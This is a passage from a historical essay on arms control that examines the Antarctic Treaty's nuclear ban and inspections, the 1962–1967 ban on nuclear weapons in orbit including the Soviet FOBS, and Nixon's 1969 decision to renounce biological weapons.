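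US officials had more success protecting things they planned to use. When Argentina tried to extend the ban to the high seas south of 60°, the United States got it to back down. Article V also left nuclear reactors legal, and the US Navy's reactor reached McMurdo Station, the main American base, in December 1961. *Atomic energy for Antarctica* (Nielsen, 2024) describes it as the first of several planned reactors. The reactor stopped generating power after ten years, half its planned life, and the clean-up removed 12,200 tonnes of contaminated hillside.

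### A precedent for space, or for nothing

Three days before the conference opened, the Defense Department told the State Department that it could accept the treaty only if the treaty set no precedent for the peaceful uses of outer space. The armed forces had ambitions in space and did not want Antarctica's rules applied there.

Civilian officials were also glad that Antarctica was so remote. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (Musto, 2019) finds that Washington at first justified the treaty as an isolated measure. This fitted its wider policy. *The Eisenhower Administration and the Origins of Regional Denuclearization* (Musto, 2019) concludes that the United States opposed nuclear-free zones in populated areas but was more interested in them in uninhabited ones. In November 1959, Antarctica's emptiness helped the State Department concede, since a ban there would not affect American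 nuclear weapons in Europe.

Phleger reversed his position in June 1960, when he defended the treaty before the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations as a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space. Senator Clair Engle objected that Antarctica might be a useful place to test nuclear weapons or to blast open harbours. Other opponents did not trust the Soviet Union, or regretted that the United States had never claimed any territory. The Senate approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21. Phleger was right about space, where negotiators reused much of the Antarctic wording in 1967. But he was arguing for a treaty already signed, so his testimony is poor evidence of what Washington had intended in 1959.

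### Why both sides accepted inspection

Phleger also told the senators that inspecting Antarctica would provide practical experience for agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament, for which Moscow was then refusing inspections. According to CSIS, the United States insisted on the right to send its own teams because joint inspections during the Korean War had gone badly. Under Article VIII of the United Nations text, inspectors answer only to their own country's courts, so a country that claims disputed land cannot arrest them for trespassing there.

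Moscow resisted inspection almost everywhere else, so its agreement to open every Antarctic station at any time is harder to explain. It most likely agreed because it had little to lose. Its stations stood outside Soviet territory, and there is no sign that they held military secrets. Muntean points out that inspection is much easier in Antarctica because sovereignty there is unsettled, and that states have no similar right to inspect in the Arctic, where ownership is clear. Moscow may also have had something to gain. British diplomats thought it feared that the Americans would disguise a weapons test as a peaceful explosion, and inspectors could have looked for preparations.

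New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations. The United States followed in 1964, and the sites it visited included two Soviet facilities. Secretary of State Dean Rusk reminded the American team that every country on the continent had been friendly and cooperative. The United States published the team's findings. By early 2024 states had carried out 60 inspections. The United States had done the most, though Muntean gives its total as 17 in his article for CSIS and 15 in his later paper. Britain had inspected the most sites, 138. The Soviet Union had the same inspection rights but seems to have been reluctant to use them. Russia took part in two joint inspections with the United States in 2012.

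Muntean reports that no inspection has found a breach of the ban on military activity. The 2020 American team saw no weapons or military equipment at the three stations it visited. It found military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, but the treaty allows military personnel who support science. In January 2020, Australia completed its most extensive inspections so far, across much of East Antarctica, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*.

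The record may be clean because inspection deterred cheating or because nobody wanted to cheat. The gaps in coverage suggest that the second reason explains much of it, because a government that badly wanted a hidden military site could have put it somewhere inspectors had never visited. Argentina and Chile have inspected only within the areas they claim, and the American team of 2020 gave its first host about 36 hours' notice.

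### Dual-use stations and missing reports

Antarctica may be becoming more useful to armed forces. Satellite ground stations and telescopes built for science can also support military navigation and surveillance. Much of the concern is about China, which opened its fifth station, Qinling, in February 2024. Sceptics reply that inspectors can visit these stations, that poor communications limit the equipment's military use, and that China has the same equipment or better elsewhere. Muntean, writing for CSIS in 2024, adds that no government has accused another of militarising the continent, and that inspecting a station is the quickest way to settle doubts about it. When he wrote, however, nobody had carried out an inspection since February 2020.

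The other check, advance notice of expeditions and military equipment, works less well. Only 10 of the 29 states with decision rights had filed an annual report in each of the ten years before their 2023 meeting. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, but later filed them for the two most recent seasons. Almost no state reported the military personnel and equipment it planned to bring, though the treaty explicitly requires this.

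Some governments are trying to fix this. At the 2025 meeting in Milan, the Netherlands, Australia and South Korea proposed greater transparency, and the parties added the subject to their work plan. Press and McGee, writing for the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, recommend fuller and faster reporting and more aerial inspection, which would help countries without their own ships and planes in the region.

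### Which explanation the record favors

On weapons, the Antarctic case supports the view that states gave up only what they did not want. The American records show no plan for nuclear weapons on the continent, and the Joint Chiefs pressed for territory instead. Washington did have uses in mind for reactors and for ships on the high seas, and it kept those uses legal.

Twelve governments went to so much trouble over a treaty because it let them trade concessions, and indifference to the weapons cannot explain that effort. Claimants kept their claims but agreed not to enforce them, and each superpower accepted limits on itself so that the same limits would bind the other. Outside pressure had a smaller effect. It changed Article V against the wishes of the United States, the strongest country at the talks, on a point where Washington had almost nothing at stake.

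The timing gives Colin Gray's paradox some support. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had visited the United States in September 1959, and relations were unusually warm, though they soured within months. The treaty survived the crises over Berlin and Cuba, which suggests that it did not depend on good relations, although a promise not to arm Antarctica was also easy to keep.

This account relies mainly on Western records, in which Soviet motives are guesses. Phleger could not decide whether Moscow wanted no article on explosions or one that would strengthen its position in the Geneva talks. The Soviet delegation's instructions from November 1959 would show which, and might also show why it accepted inspection. Soviet military planning papers matter more. If officers asked for a missile or submarine base in Antarctica and the leadership refused, one superpower did give up a weapon site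 it wanted, and American fears were better founded than Beck believes. If the planners never raised the idea, Moscow gave up as little as Washington did by accepting the ban on weapons.

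## Outer space, 1962–1967: whether orbital bombs were worth having

No American or Soviet plan to put nuclear weapons in Antarctica is known, but both countries worked on weapons for orbit. The US Air Force studied orbital weapons for years, and by the spring of 1962 two Soviet design teams were developing missiles that would drop a warhead from orbit. Space is therefore a better test than Antarctica of the claim that states gave up only weapons they did not want, because historians can see who asked for orbital weapons and who turned them down.

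### How a bomb would come down from orbit

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 17,000 miles an hour, and a bomb released from it would keep orbiting beside it unless a rocket slowed the bomb. Stopping the bomb above its target, so that it fell straight down, would take far too much fuel. But according to *The Province of All Mankind*, Robert Buchheim of the Rand Corporation, a government-funded think tank, told a congressional committee in the late 1950s that a slanting descent over several thousand miles was quite practical. Controllers on the ground could order the descent, or a crew in orbit could steer the bomb.

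Orbital motion also causes most of the drawbacks. A low satellite takes about ninety minutes to circle the Earth, which turns beneath it, so it can hit a given target only occasionally. A country that wanted to strike at any moment would need a large fleet, and putting a warhead into orbit takes a more powerful rocket than sending it across an ocean. The long descent makes the warhead less accurate. An enemy could track the satellites and shoot at them, and commanders would have to trust a radio link to weapons that no technician could reach. Within months of Hiroshima, the physicist Louis Ridenour wrote a short story about the problem of control. In a world with 5,000 armed satellites, an earthquake cuts off an American command post, and an officer mistakes it for an attack and orders a strike on Denmark, the first country on the list of suspects.

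American officials were skeptical of orbital bombs long before anyone proposed a ban. At a Rand conference in 1949, participants agreed that atomic warheads were too heavy for the rockets of the day. In 1955 the National Security Council, which advises the president, judged that a satellite would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. In 1958 President Eisenhower's science advisers were also doubtful, and Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, forbade the Air Force to include bombardment satellites in its plans. The first Western proposals to reserve space for peaceful purposes date from 1957, according to the Arms Control Association, so officials did not make the 1949 and 1955 judgments to justify a ban.

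### Who wanted the weapon

Two Air Force generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, objected to Quarles's order because they thought the Soviet Union might build such weapons. Eisenhower still allowed preliminary research, and the Air Force began studies with titles such as *Strategic Orbital System* and *Earth Satellite Weapon System*. Most of these studies are still secret, so it is hard to judge their arguments. Two Air Force engineers, Majors Paul Bartlett and Relf Fenley, admitted in public that crewed bombers in orbit would need far more thrust, and so more money, than aircraft or missiles, but they pointed out that the ancient Egyptians had spent a large share of their national income on pyramids.

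Other supporters had better arguments. Bombs in orbit would need few people and no large bases, and satellites in varying orbits might be hard to find. Frank Bristow of the *Los Angeles Times* thought they might also prevent an accidental war, because a government that expected its orbital weapons to survive a surprise attack could check whether an alarm was real before firing its missiles.

Thomas Schelling, the arms control theorist, also thought orbital bombs deserved serious consideration. Buono quotes him calling the public outcry against them "intellectual laziness". Schelling did not expect the bombs to replace missiles, submarines or bombers. But a Soviet leader planning a surprise attack would have to destroy every American force that could strike back, and another force based somewhere else would make him less sure of success. In that case, a ban could make war slightly more likely.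 Schelling thought people had turned the ban into a test of whether the superpowers were serious about disarmament. He compared them to someone who gives up smoking for his health, treats quitting as a test of resolve, and sticks to it even after hearing that smoking is healthy.

Both arguments depend on the satellites surviving an attack, which the CIA doubted in 1962. It judged that orbital weapons would compare badly with missiles until the end of the decade, for reasons including vulnerability, accuracy, reaction time and flexibility in choosing targets.

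The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban that year with later decades in mind. They expected progress might soon make orbital weapons competitive with missiles launched from land and submarines. They said a ban would hamper other military space programs and set a precedent for arms control without inspection. They also feared it would give the Soviet Union time to develop the weapon secretly. The Chiefs were protecting an option, as the American delegation had done when it defended peaceful nuclear explosions in Antarctica, but in this case part of the American armed forces had spent years working on it.

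There was also some reason to fear that the Soviet Union would put bombs in orbit first. In August 1960 a Soviet spacecraft carrying dogs and rats landed within seven miles of its target. After the first cosmonauts flew in 1961, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his rockets could carry "other loads" and direct them to any place on Earth.

### A ban without inspectors

In the spring of 1962, at the disarmament talks in Geneva, Canada's foreign minister proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. The American delegation had no warning. Both superpowers had already said they would accept such a ban, but only as part of general and complete disarmament, a plan that one American official called "pie-in-the-sky". The Canadian proposal would have removed that condition as an excuse for delay.

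Kennedy was more worried about spy satellites. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (26 May 1962), he told the State Department to form a committee on space negotiations. Satellite reconnaissance was the only program he named as needing protection. The committee was to find a negotiating position that kept the satellites secret and free to operate while the United States continued to work for disarmament in space.

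These two aims were hard to combine. The State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) lists 17 policy recommendations from 10 July. Officials should avoid the term "reconnaissance" satellites in public and say "observation" or "photographic" instead. They should not allow inspection of satellites before launch, except under certain disarmament agreements. Yet under the last recommendation, the United States would continue to propose a ban on orbital weapons only as part of general disarmament, with inspection of all missile and space launches. Those inspections could have exposed its own most secret satellites.

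The committee at first advised Kennedy to oppose a separate ban because it did not provide for inspection. According to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025), defense officials also worried that foreign inspectors would learn about the spy satellites, which were run by an agency whose existence was secret until 1992. Another worry was that the United States had no means of detecting a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit.

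In July Kennedy himself reopened the question of inspection, asking whether the United States had to insist on it in every field. He suggested that the ban might be declaratory, with each side using its own instruments to watch the other. In Porteous's account, Kennedy was rejecting his officials' unanimous advice, while in Buono's he was ready to accept it but first wanted to know whether anyone had studied the alternative. Raymond Garthoff, the committee's executive secretary, replied that nobody had fully appraised it, and Kennedy ordered more work.

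Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced the new line in a White House-approved speech in Indiana on 5 September. Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Claims No Interest in Orbiting Thermonuclear Weapons* quotes him as saying that either superpower could now put such weapons in orbit, but that doing so was "just not rational military strategy" for either side in the foreseeable future. Gilpatric said the United States had no program to do it, and that nothing would encourage a Soviet program more than an American one. This was close to unilateral renunciation, but it depended on Soviet restraint. Gilpatric said the United States would follow if the Soviet Union went ahead, and a policy paper published by the State Department contains the same condition, that America would not deploy these weapons "so long as the USSR refrains".

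On 2 October Kennedy approved the arms control agency's recommendation to seek a declaratory ban, despite the Joint Chiefs' objections. Kaysen (1962), in *Memo to: The Secretary of State*, told the departments of the decision and added that Kennedy wanted to know before anyone raised the proposal at the United Nations. On 17 October, in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, an American official raised the idea with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Gromyko replied that the United States would also have to remove its bases from Europe and Asia.

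The idea revived in June 1963, when Mexico put forward a draft treaty. In September a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Garthoff privately that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection, and Garthoff answered that Washington would not insist on it. On 19 September Gromyko told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space, and Moscow dropped its demand about bases. Porteous gives Garthoff much of the credit. Garthoff's assurance probably helped, but relations were already improving, and the two governments had signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August.

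Kennedy's senior advisers met on 8 October to decide what form the ban should take. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* shows that Gromyko wanted something close to a formal agreement. Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred a UN resolution, which would not be binding, and Kennedy thought a resolution would avoid problems with Congress. Rusk also doubted that Washington could prevent a resolution, and another official expected Mexico and Canada to introduce one whether or not the United States did. Smaller countries could make it awkward for the superpowers to keep postponing a promise, even though they could not stop either one from putting bombs in orbit.

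At the same meeting the Joint Chiefs gave up their last exception. They had preferred the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons" because they wanted to be free to place small nuclear weapons in orbit. Rusk said Washington should not enter into the arrangement unless it could say, if asked, that the phrase covered all nuclear weapons. The Chiefs' representative agreed. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department said nobody had a clear idea why the exception was necessary.

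The General Assembly adopted the agreed text as Resolution 1884 on 17 October 1963, exactly a year after Gromyko's refusal. The resolution called on states not to put such weapons in space or help others do so.

### What Washington gained

At the 8 October meeting, the CIA's representative asked only whether the Soviets would agree not to debate other uses of space. Rusk thought they would. He said they seemed to be tacitly accepting reconnaissance satellites and flying some of their own. The representative replied that this had been the CIA's only problem.

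Moscow had long called spying from overhead a violation of its sovereignty, and in 1962 the CIA expected Soviet negotiators to demand a ban on spy satellites in return for a ban on bombs. Resolution 1884 did not ban spy satellites. It also helped Washington establish a distinction it had been pressing since the previous summer between military satellites that only watched, which it called peaceful, and those that carried weapons, which it called aggressive. Buono considers Soviet assent to spy satellites the biggest gain of all.

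Yet the Soviet Union does not seem to have accepted spy satellites in exchange for the ban. Buono attributes the change mainly to the growing usefulness of its own spy satellites, and partly to a realisation that secrecy was leading Americans to overestimate Soviet strength. Both reasons would have applied without a ban on bombs. On the American side, the satellites do explain the terms of the agreement. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, American negotiators in 1966 had instructions to abandon the treaty talks if access to satellites became a requirement, which suggests that Washington valued its satellites more than a ban. But this does not show that Washington would have built orbital bombs if Moscow had gone on objecting to spy satellites, and Gilpatric had already said that it had no reason to build them.

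The Kennedy administration also wanted to avoid the political problems of having Soviet nuclear weapons constantly pass overhead, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. The arms control agency expected that after the first bombs went into orbit, each side would build weapons to destroy the other's satellites, then satellites that could evade those weapons, and so on. It called this process a "grim game".

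### The treaty talks of 1966

By 1966 both governments were willing to make the promise binding. Each submitted a full draft on 16 June, and Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, later recalled that they already agreed on 80 percent when negotiations opened in Geneva on 12 July. Buono calls the drafts "remarkably similar", but Masson-Zwaan (2023), in *Widening the horizons of outer space law*, stresses that the American draft dealt only with the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered the whole of space. If so, the binding ban on orbital bombs came from the Soviet side. The Americans soon accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with any of their plans.

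They argued much longer about inspecting the Moon, where neither country had a base. The Soviet delegation said that the unrestricted access the Americans wanted might endanger a base and its crew, and offered visits on a basis of reciprocity instead. The Americans worried that if the Soviet Union never inspected anyone else, it could claim that nobody had the right to inspect it. They eventually accepted the condition, partly because they thought everyone would see through such an excuse.

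The Soviet demand for equal access to tracking stations nearly ended the talks. Moscow feared that countries friendly to the United States would otherwise deny it access, but Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all had tracking agreements with the United States, objected. On 22 September Rusk warned Gromyko that the two superpowers might be the only signatories. The United States offered to discuss Soviet tracking from American territory. Soviet officials had also realised that their rule might entitle the Americans to build stations on Soviet soil. On 4 October the Soviet delegation submitted a compromise that left each country free to make its own arrangements.

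India failed to get conventional weapons banned too, but developing countries mostly pressed for things other than arms limits. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, wanted to forbid hostile propaganda by satellite and to make the space powers share their facilities. President William Tubman of Liberia proposed halting all space exploration for up to ten years. The arms limits in the final text went no further than what the superpowers already accepted.

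The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty but pointed out in September 1966 that the United States could not verify whether a satellite carried a weapon of mass destruction. The Pentagon had designed an interceptor to examine satellites at close range, possibly with detectors for nuclear material, but Porteous records that it lost its funding before any test flight. The Johnson administration replied that it did not need to look inside every satellite. In a December 1966 paper quoted in The Space Review, officials argued that a single bomb in orbit would not upset the strategic balance, and that a useful force would need many satellites and a large support organisation, which would be extremely difficult to hide. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had reasoned similarly in 1963, saying that 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be a reason to worry. The Senate questioned officials closely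 in March 1967 and approved the treaty on 25 April by 88 votes to 0.

### FOBS, a missile that used part of an orbit

Two days before the signing in January 1967, the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test of the fractional orbital bombardment system. It had begun work on such weapons in March 1961 and continued through Resolution 1884 and the treaty talks. In 1965 it dropped two designs in favour of a modified R-36 missile, which weighed 180 tons when fuelled and carried a warhead of two to three megatons.

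The American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced the tests on 3 November. The Department of Defense's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967) explains what the Soviets stood to gain. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles, where radar can detect it from far away, while FOBS would stay at about 100 miles. Nobody could tell where the warhead would land until it began its descent, roughly 500 miles and three minutes from the target. The flight could also be up to ten minutes shorter than an ordinary missile's.

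To achieve this, the Soviets accepted a smaller warhead and much worse accuracy. McNamara said FOBS could not hit missile silos reliably and that there was no reason to use it against cities, since they could not be moved in response to a warning. He thought its targets were the roughly 40 American bomber bases, where aircraft might not take off in time if the warning were a few minutes shorter. He added that a new type of radar would restore about 15 minutes of warning, and that the United States had rejected the same weapon years earlier. McNamara had an interest in calming the public, but his assessment matches the CIA's secret estimate in 1962 that such a weapon would have minimal military value in the near term.

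When a reporter asked about the agreement on weapons in space, McNamara said the Soviets had promised not to place warheads in full orbit, and this was only a fractional orbit. Edward Welsh, a White House space official, wrote the next day that the treaty does not mention full orbits. He argued that an object is in orbit once it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if someone brings it down before it completes a circuit.

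Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff thought there was a stronger defence. In a memo filed with the Department of Defense transcript, he pointed out that Article IV of the treaty bans objects "carrying" nuclear weapons, and there was no evidence that the test vehicles carried any. The treaty did not forbid developing or testing a system that could carry them. Keeny also disliked McNamara's emphasis on fractions of an orbit. The Soviet missile could clearly make several circuits, and Washington had not thought about what to say if one did so with no sign of a warhead. The State Department nevertheless told its embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be legal, because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

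A West German official wondered why Washington had decided to announce this. The Space Review suggests that the Johnson administration needed Soviet cooperation to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mattered far more to it. Another reason, according to Keeny, was that accusations nobody could prove would damage the space treaty's reputation around the world. The lenient reading seems to have lasted. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented the Sarmat missile with a video of it attacking from the south. The State Department condemned Russia's new weapons as violations of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not allege a breach of Article IV of the space treaty.

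### Low-hanging fruit

Sceptics call the ban on orbital weapons low-hanging fruit because the superpowers only gave up something neither wanted to do. For the United States this is mostly right. Officials had judged the weapon inferior by 1955, and in 1963 the Defense Department could not explain why it needed an exception. But the government was divided. Some Air Force leaders wanted to work on orbital bombs, and Quarles had to forbid it. Kennedy later had to override the Joint Chiefs. Civilians who thought the weapon was a bad investment won the argument.

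Less is known about the Soviet side. The three Soviet programs that Buono described were all for fractional orbits, which the United States believed the treaty did not ban. The Soviet Union kept the one orbital weapon it was building and gave up the right to station warheads in orbit, which it may never have planned to do.

FOBS also weakens the sceptics' argument, because it shows that a government may still build a poor weapon, particularly when each side suspects the other of doing so. FOBS was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead, but the Soviet Union built it anyway because it might do one job better. Gilpatric and the arms control agency feared this kind of race in bombardment satellites. No one can say how likely such a race was without the ban, but the ban made it less likely by giving both governments a reason to hold back and a standard by which to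 judge each other.

The treaty also ruled out a weapon that some in Washington may have wanted. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning to put nuclear-armed missile interceptors in orbit. The State Department concluded internally that this would break the treaty, since nobody could tell a defensive nuclear weapon in orbit from an offensive one. According to The Space Review, the Joint Chiefs had sought their exception in 1963 to allow such a system.

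### The alleged Russian weapon

In 2024 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Putin denied it. Such a weapon would explode in space rather than bombard targets on Earth, but stationing it in orbit would plainly violate Article IV. Porteous describes its development as a violation too, but on the reading that Keeny and the State Department adopted in 1967, a state breaks the treaty only when it puts the warhead into space.

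On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban and to call on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia argued that the text should have covered all weapons in space, which is close to what India had asked for in 1966.

The allegation is a problem for the reasoning that made the treaty acceptable without inspection. American officials said in 1966 that one hidden bomb would not matter, because bombarding a country from orbit would take a great many. But a single bomb might be enough to destroy satellites. Porteous cites a study by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which found that one low-yield explosion at high altitude could disable every unhardened satellite in low orbit within weeks or months. About 90 percent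 of satellites are in low orbit, and the commercial companies that launched most of them have largely stopped paying for protection against radiation. Counting objects in space, as Wiesner suggested, would also give little warning now that more than 48,600 are tracked.

Porteous recommends that states give notice of nuclear payloads and agree on rules for inspecting one another's satellites in orbit, using gamma-ray or X-ray sensors that would reveal a warhead but no other secrets. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it was in 1962, since the United States now admits that it has spy satellites, and spacecraft have already approached and examined other spacecraft. The range of the sensors is more doubtful. Porteous writes that modern ones can detect nuclear material from "significant distances" but gives no example. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so an inspecting spacecraft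 would probably have to come very close to a satellite, and the satellite's owner might mistake the approach for an attack.

In September 2025, when Porteous wrote, states could still rely only on their own intelligence, and Russia rejected what the United States said its intelligence showed. If Russia does put the weapon in orbit, that will be the first known breach of the treaty's nuclear ban, and it will support the sceptics' prediction that states would keep the ban only until a bomb in orbit became worth having.

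## Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, 1969–1970

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons that the army had already made, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Antarctic and space treaties had not required the United States to destroy anything. Historians can follow Nixon's decision more closely than the negotiation of either treaty, because the government has released many of the papers behind it. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the most important ones, including minutes of the meeting at which Nixon's advisers debated the decision. The papers are especially useful because neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, mentions the decision in his memoirs, as Wampler (2001) notes in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*.

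### A small stockpile and a plant on standby

General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in November 1969 that the United States had pounds of biological agents, not tons. An inventory the following July listed 220 pounds of anthrax. The army also had 23,000 cartridges loaded with botulinum toxin and a supply of staphylococcal enterotoxin, a bacterial poison that would disable soldiers for six to thirty hours with something like severe food poisoning. (Officials put the supply at a few hundred pounds in December and at 100 pounds in January.)

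The production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, mattered more than the stockpile. Wheeler said the plant could start work within 30 days, but would take two or three years to reopen if it were closed. About 80 percent of the program was research, development and testing. Agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year.

These figures help reconcile Tucker's account of a formidable arsenal with Meselson's recollection that the armed services did not want it. Tucker writes in Issues in Science and Technology that Nixon ended the program just as it reached fruition after 25 years. The program had a proven technology, a modest stockpile and a plant on standby, which is roughly what one would expect if the army's scientists had succeeded but the services had ordered very little.

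The scientists had done a lot of testing. Meselson told Statecraft that hundreds of conscientious objectors from the Seventh-day Adventist Church volunteered to be infected with tularemia, a bacterial disease, and were then cured with antibiotics. This gave planners an accurate human dose, which they lacked for most germs. In Utah, researchers blew the bacteria that cause Q fever over vaccinated soldiers strapped to chairs among cages of animals.

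Other secret trials took place in cities. In the New York subway, testers dropped light bulbs filled with stand-ins for germs, and at Washington National Airport, men with briefcases sprayed a similar substance. More tests took place in California and Texas and over the Florida Keys. Together with the sea trials of 1964, these tests suggested that an attacker could cover a large area from upwind or release germs in a crowded building with hand-carried equipment. The city trials showed how germs might spread, but they could not show how many people would fall ill.

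The government was much less clear about what the weapons were for. President Eisenhower had allowed commanders to consider using chemical and biological weapons in a general war, with the president's approval. In 1964 General J. H. Rothschild, a retired head of the program, said that spreading brucellosis over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. In the mid-1960s officials began to say that the United States would not use lethal agents first, which is hard to reconcile with Rothschild's idea unless the Soviets had already used them. National Security Council staff reviewed the issue in 1969 and found no "comprehensive or coherent national policy".

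### The review that Laird asked for

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review on 30 April 1969 because he expected the already considerable criticism to grow. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, describes a 1967 petition to President Johnson from thousands of scientists, repeated complaints at the United Nations about American chemicals in Vietnam, and an outcry over a nerve gas accident at the army's Dugway testing ground. Congress was also making the program harder to keep before Nixon made his decision. In 1969 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove the entire $16 million for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons, and amendments in August restricted open-air tests and the purchase of delivery systems.

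Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). He asked officials to examine the threat, the military usefulness of the weapons, plans for using and testing them, and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Nixon later said there had been no such review for more than 15 years.

The Defense Department was late with its contribution, so Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird had told an assistant that he wanted to include the views of all the interested parts of the department, and that he expected to be consulted while the papers were being written. Laird's office recommended keeping only defensive research, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons and the ability to make more. Kissinger's staff therefore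 could not treat the Pentagon as simply for or against the program.

Nixon's outside science advisers had finished their own study that summer. They recommended renouncing all offensive biological warfare, destroying the stockpile and never building another. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, endorsed the recommendations in a memo to Kissinger on 22 October. He also urged Nixon to publicise any such decision widely, because earlier policy had left people cynical.

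There were three main arguments against biological weapons. First, the weapons were slow. DuBridge estimated that two weeks might pass before an attack took effect, and another two before the United States could retaliate. Second, they were unpredictable, because nobody knew how a disease would spread or whether it would start an epidemic. Third, they duplicated nuclear weapons, which already gave an enemy an overwhelming reason not to attack American cities with germs. A biological weapon might still help a country that struck first, but it was much less useful to one that intended only to retaliate.

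The Review Group, a committee, discussed a draft on 30 October. Kissinger found the draft's list of 11 issues unhelpful and regrouped them into biological weapons, chemical weapons, and the Geneva Protocol together with tear gas. The group sent the paper back with instructions to clarify the difference between offensive and defensive research, and to add a question about Britain's draft treaty banning biological weapons (Nixon Library, 2019).

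In the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger's staff had already called deterrence and retaliation "doubtful at best" as reasons for having biological weapons. They also told him that with continued research and a plant kept ready, the United States could quickly start making agents again, so at this stage renunciation looked fairly easy to reverse.

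The revised study was the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), dated 10 November. From it Kissinger drew four options for the president:

- keep both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons;
- keep only the incapacitating ones;
- keep research, for offence as well as defence;
- keep research for defence only, with enough offensive work to avoid being surprised by a new technology.

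Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option, and Kissinger recommended it. It was also the only one that would let the United States support the British draft without major changes.

### The meeting of 18 November

Nixon opened the National Security Council meeting by calling the subject unpleasant and saying they had little real knowledge of it. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had planned to begin his briefing by admitting that the United States knew very little about Soviet capabilities and intentions. Neither side could therefore base its argument on an estimate of the Soviet stockpile.

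Wheeler defended chemical weapons first and then biological ones. He said the biological program's main value was to deter an attack, and that it gave the country a modest ability to retaliate if deterrence failed. Without it, he argued, the United States would have to answer a germ attack with massive conventional or nuclear force, and a nuclear reply risked escalation. The program was cheap, no other non-communist country had one, and nobody could verify what an enemy had. The Chiefs thought it would be a catastrophe if the country were attacked and could not respond, so they wanted to keep the stockpile and the option to produce more.

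The case for keeping biological weapons was weak on deterrence. An enemy that did not fear American bombers and missiles would hardly fear a disease that might take weeks to appear. DuBridge noted this delay and said that biological weapons were not of great value for retaliation. Philip Farley, deputy director of the arms control agency, said his agency would welcome limiting American work to research and development.

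Wheeler then retreated, saying that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal program aimed at defence. He said this before Laird had spoken, so the minutes do not show Laird overruling firm opposition from him in front of the president. Laird had already made his position clear to Kissinger by telephone, and Wheeler may have known that he would lose. But he also seems to have been defending an option that his colleagues did not value highly.

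Laird argued that giving up biological weapons could help the administration keep its chemical weapons. He called it a "bad trap" to treat the two together, because people who opposed biological weapons then opposed chemical weapons as well. He thought chemical weapons were necessary for deterrence and biological weapons had no deterrent value. He wanted to renounce biological weapons, continue research and immunization, and prepare a plan for handling Congress and the public.

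Secretary of State William Rogers said there was not really much disagreement. Nixon spent much of the rest of the discussion on how to present the decision. He suggested moving some research to the health department, which would relax the scientists and still provide the information the military needed. He wanted a simple statement within 48 hours.

A week later Kissinger sent the departments their orders in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*. The United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, confine its program to defensive research and dispose of its stocks. It would reaffirm that it would not use lethal chemicals first, and extend that promise to incapacitating chemicals but not to tear gas or herbicides. The order also allowed research on offensive aspects of germs where defence required it. Wright objects that this made what was permissible depend on the researcher's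 motive, in a field where offensive and defensive work can look the same.

Nixon renounced biological weapons without a Soviet promise, whereas Roswell Gilpatric's 1962 statement on orbital weapons depended on Soviet restraint. Nixon said intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programs. The first annual review of the policy, in February 1971, found American intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programs inadequate.

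### Sorting out the motives

Wright thinks the precise reasons for the decision are unclear, and none of the released papers ranks them. But the records show who raised each reason and when, and the evidence is much stronger for some reasons than for others.

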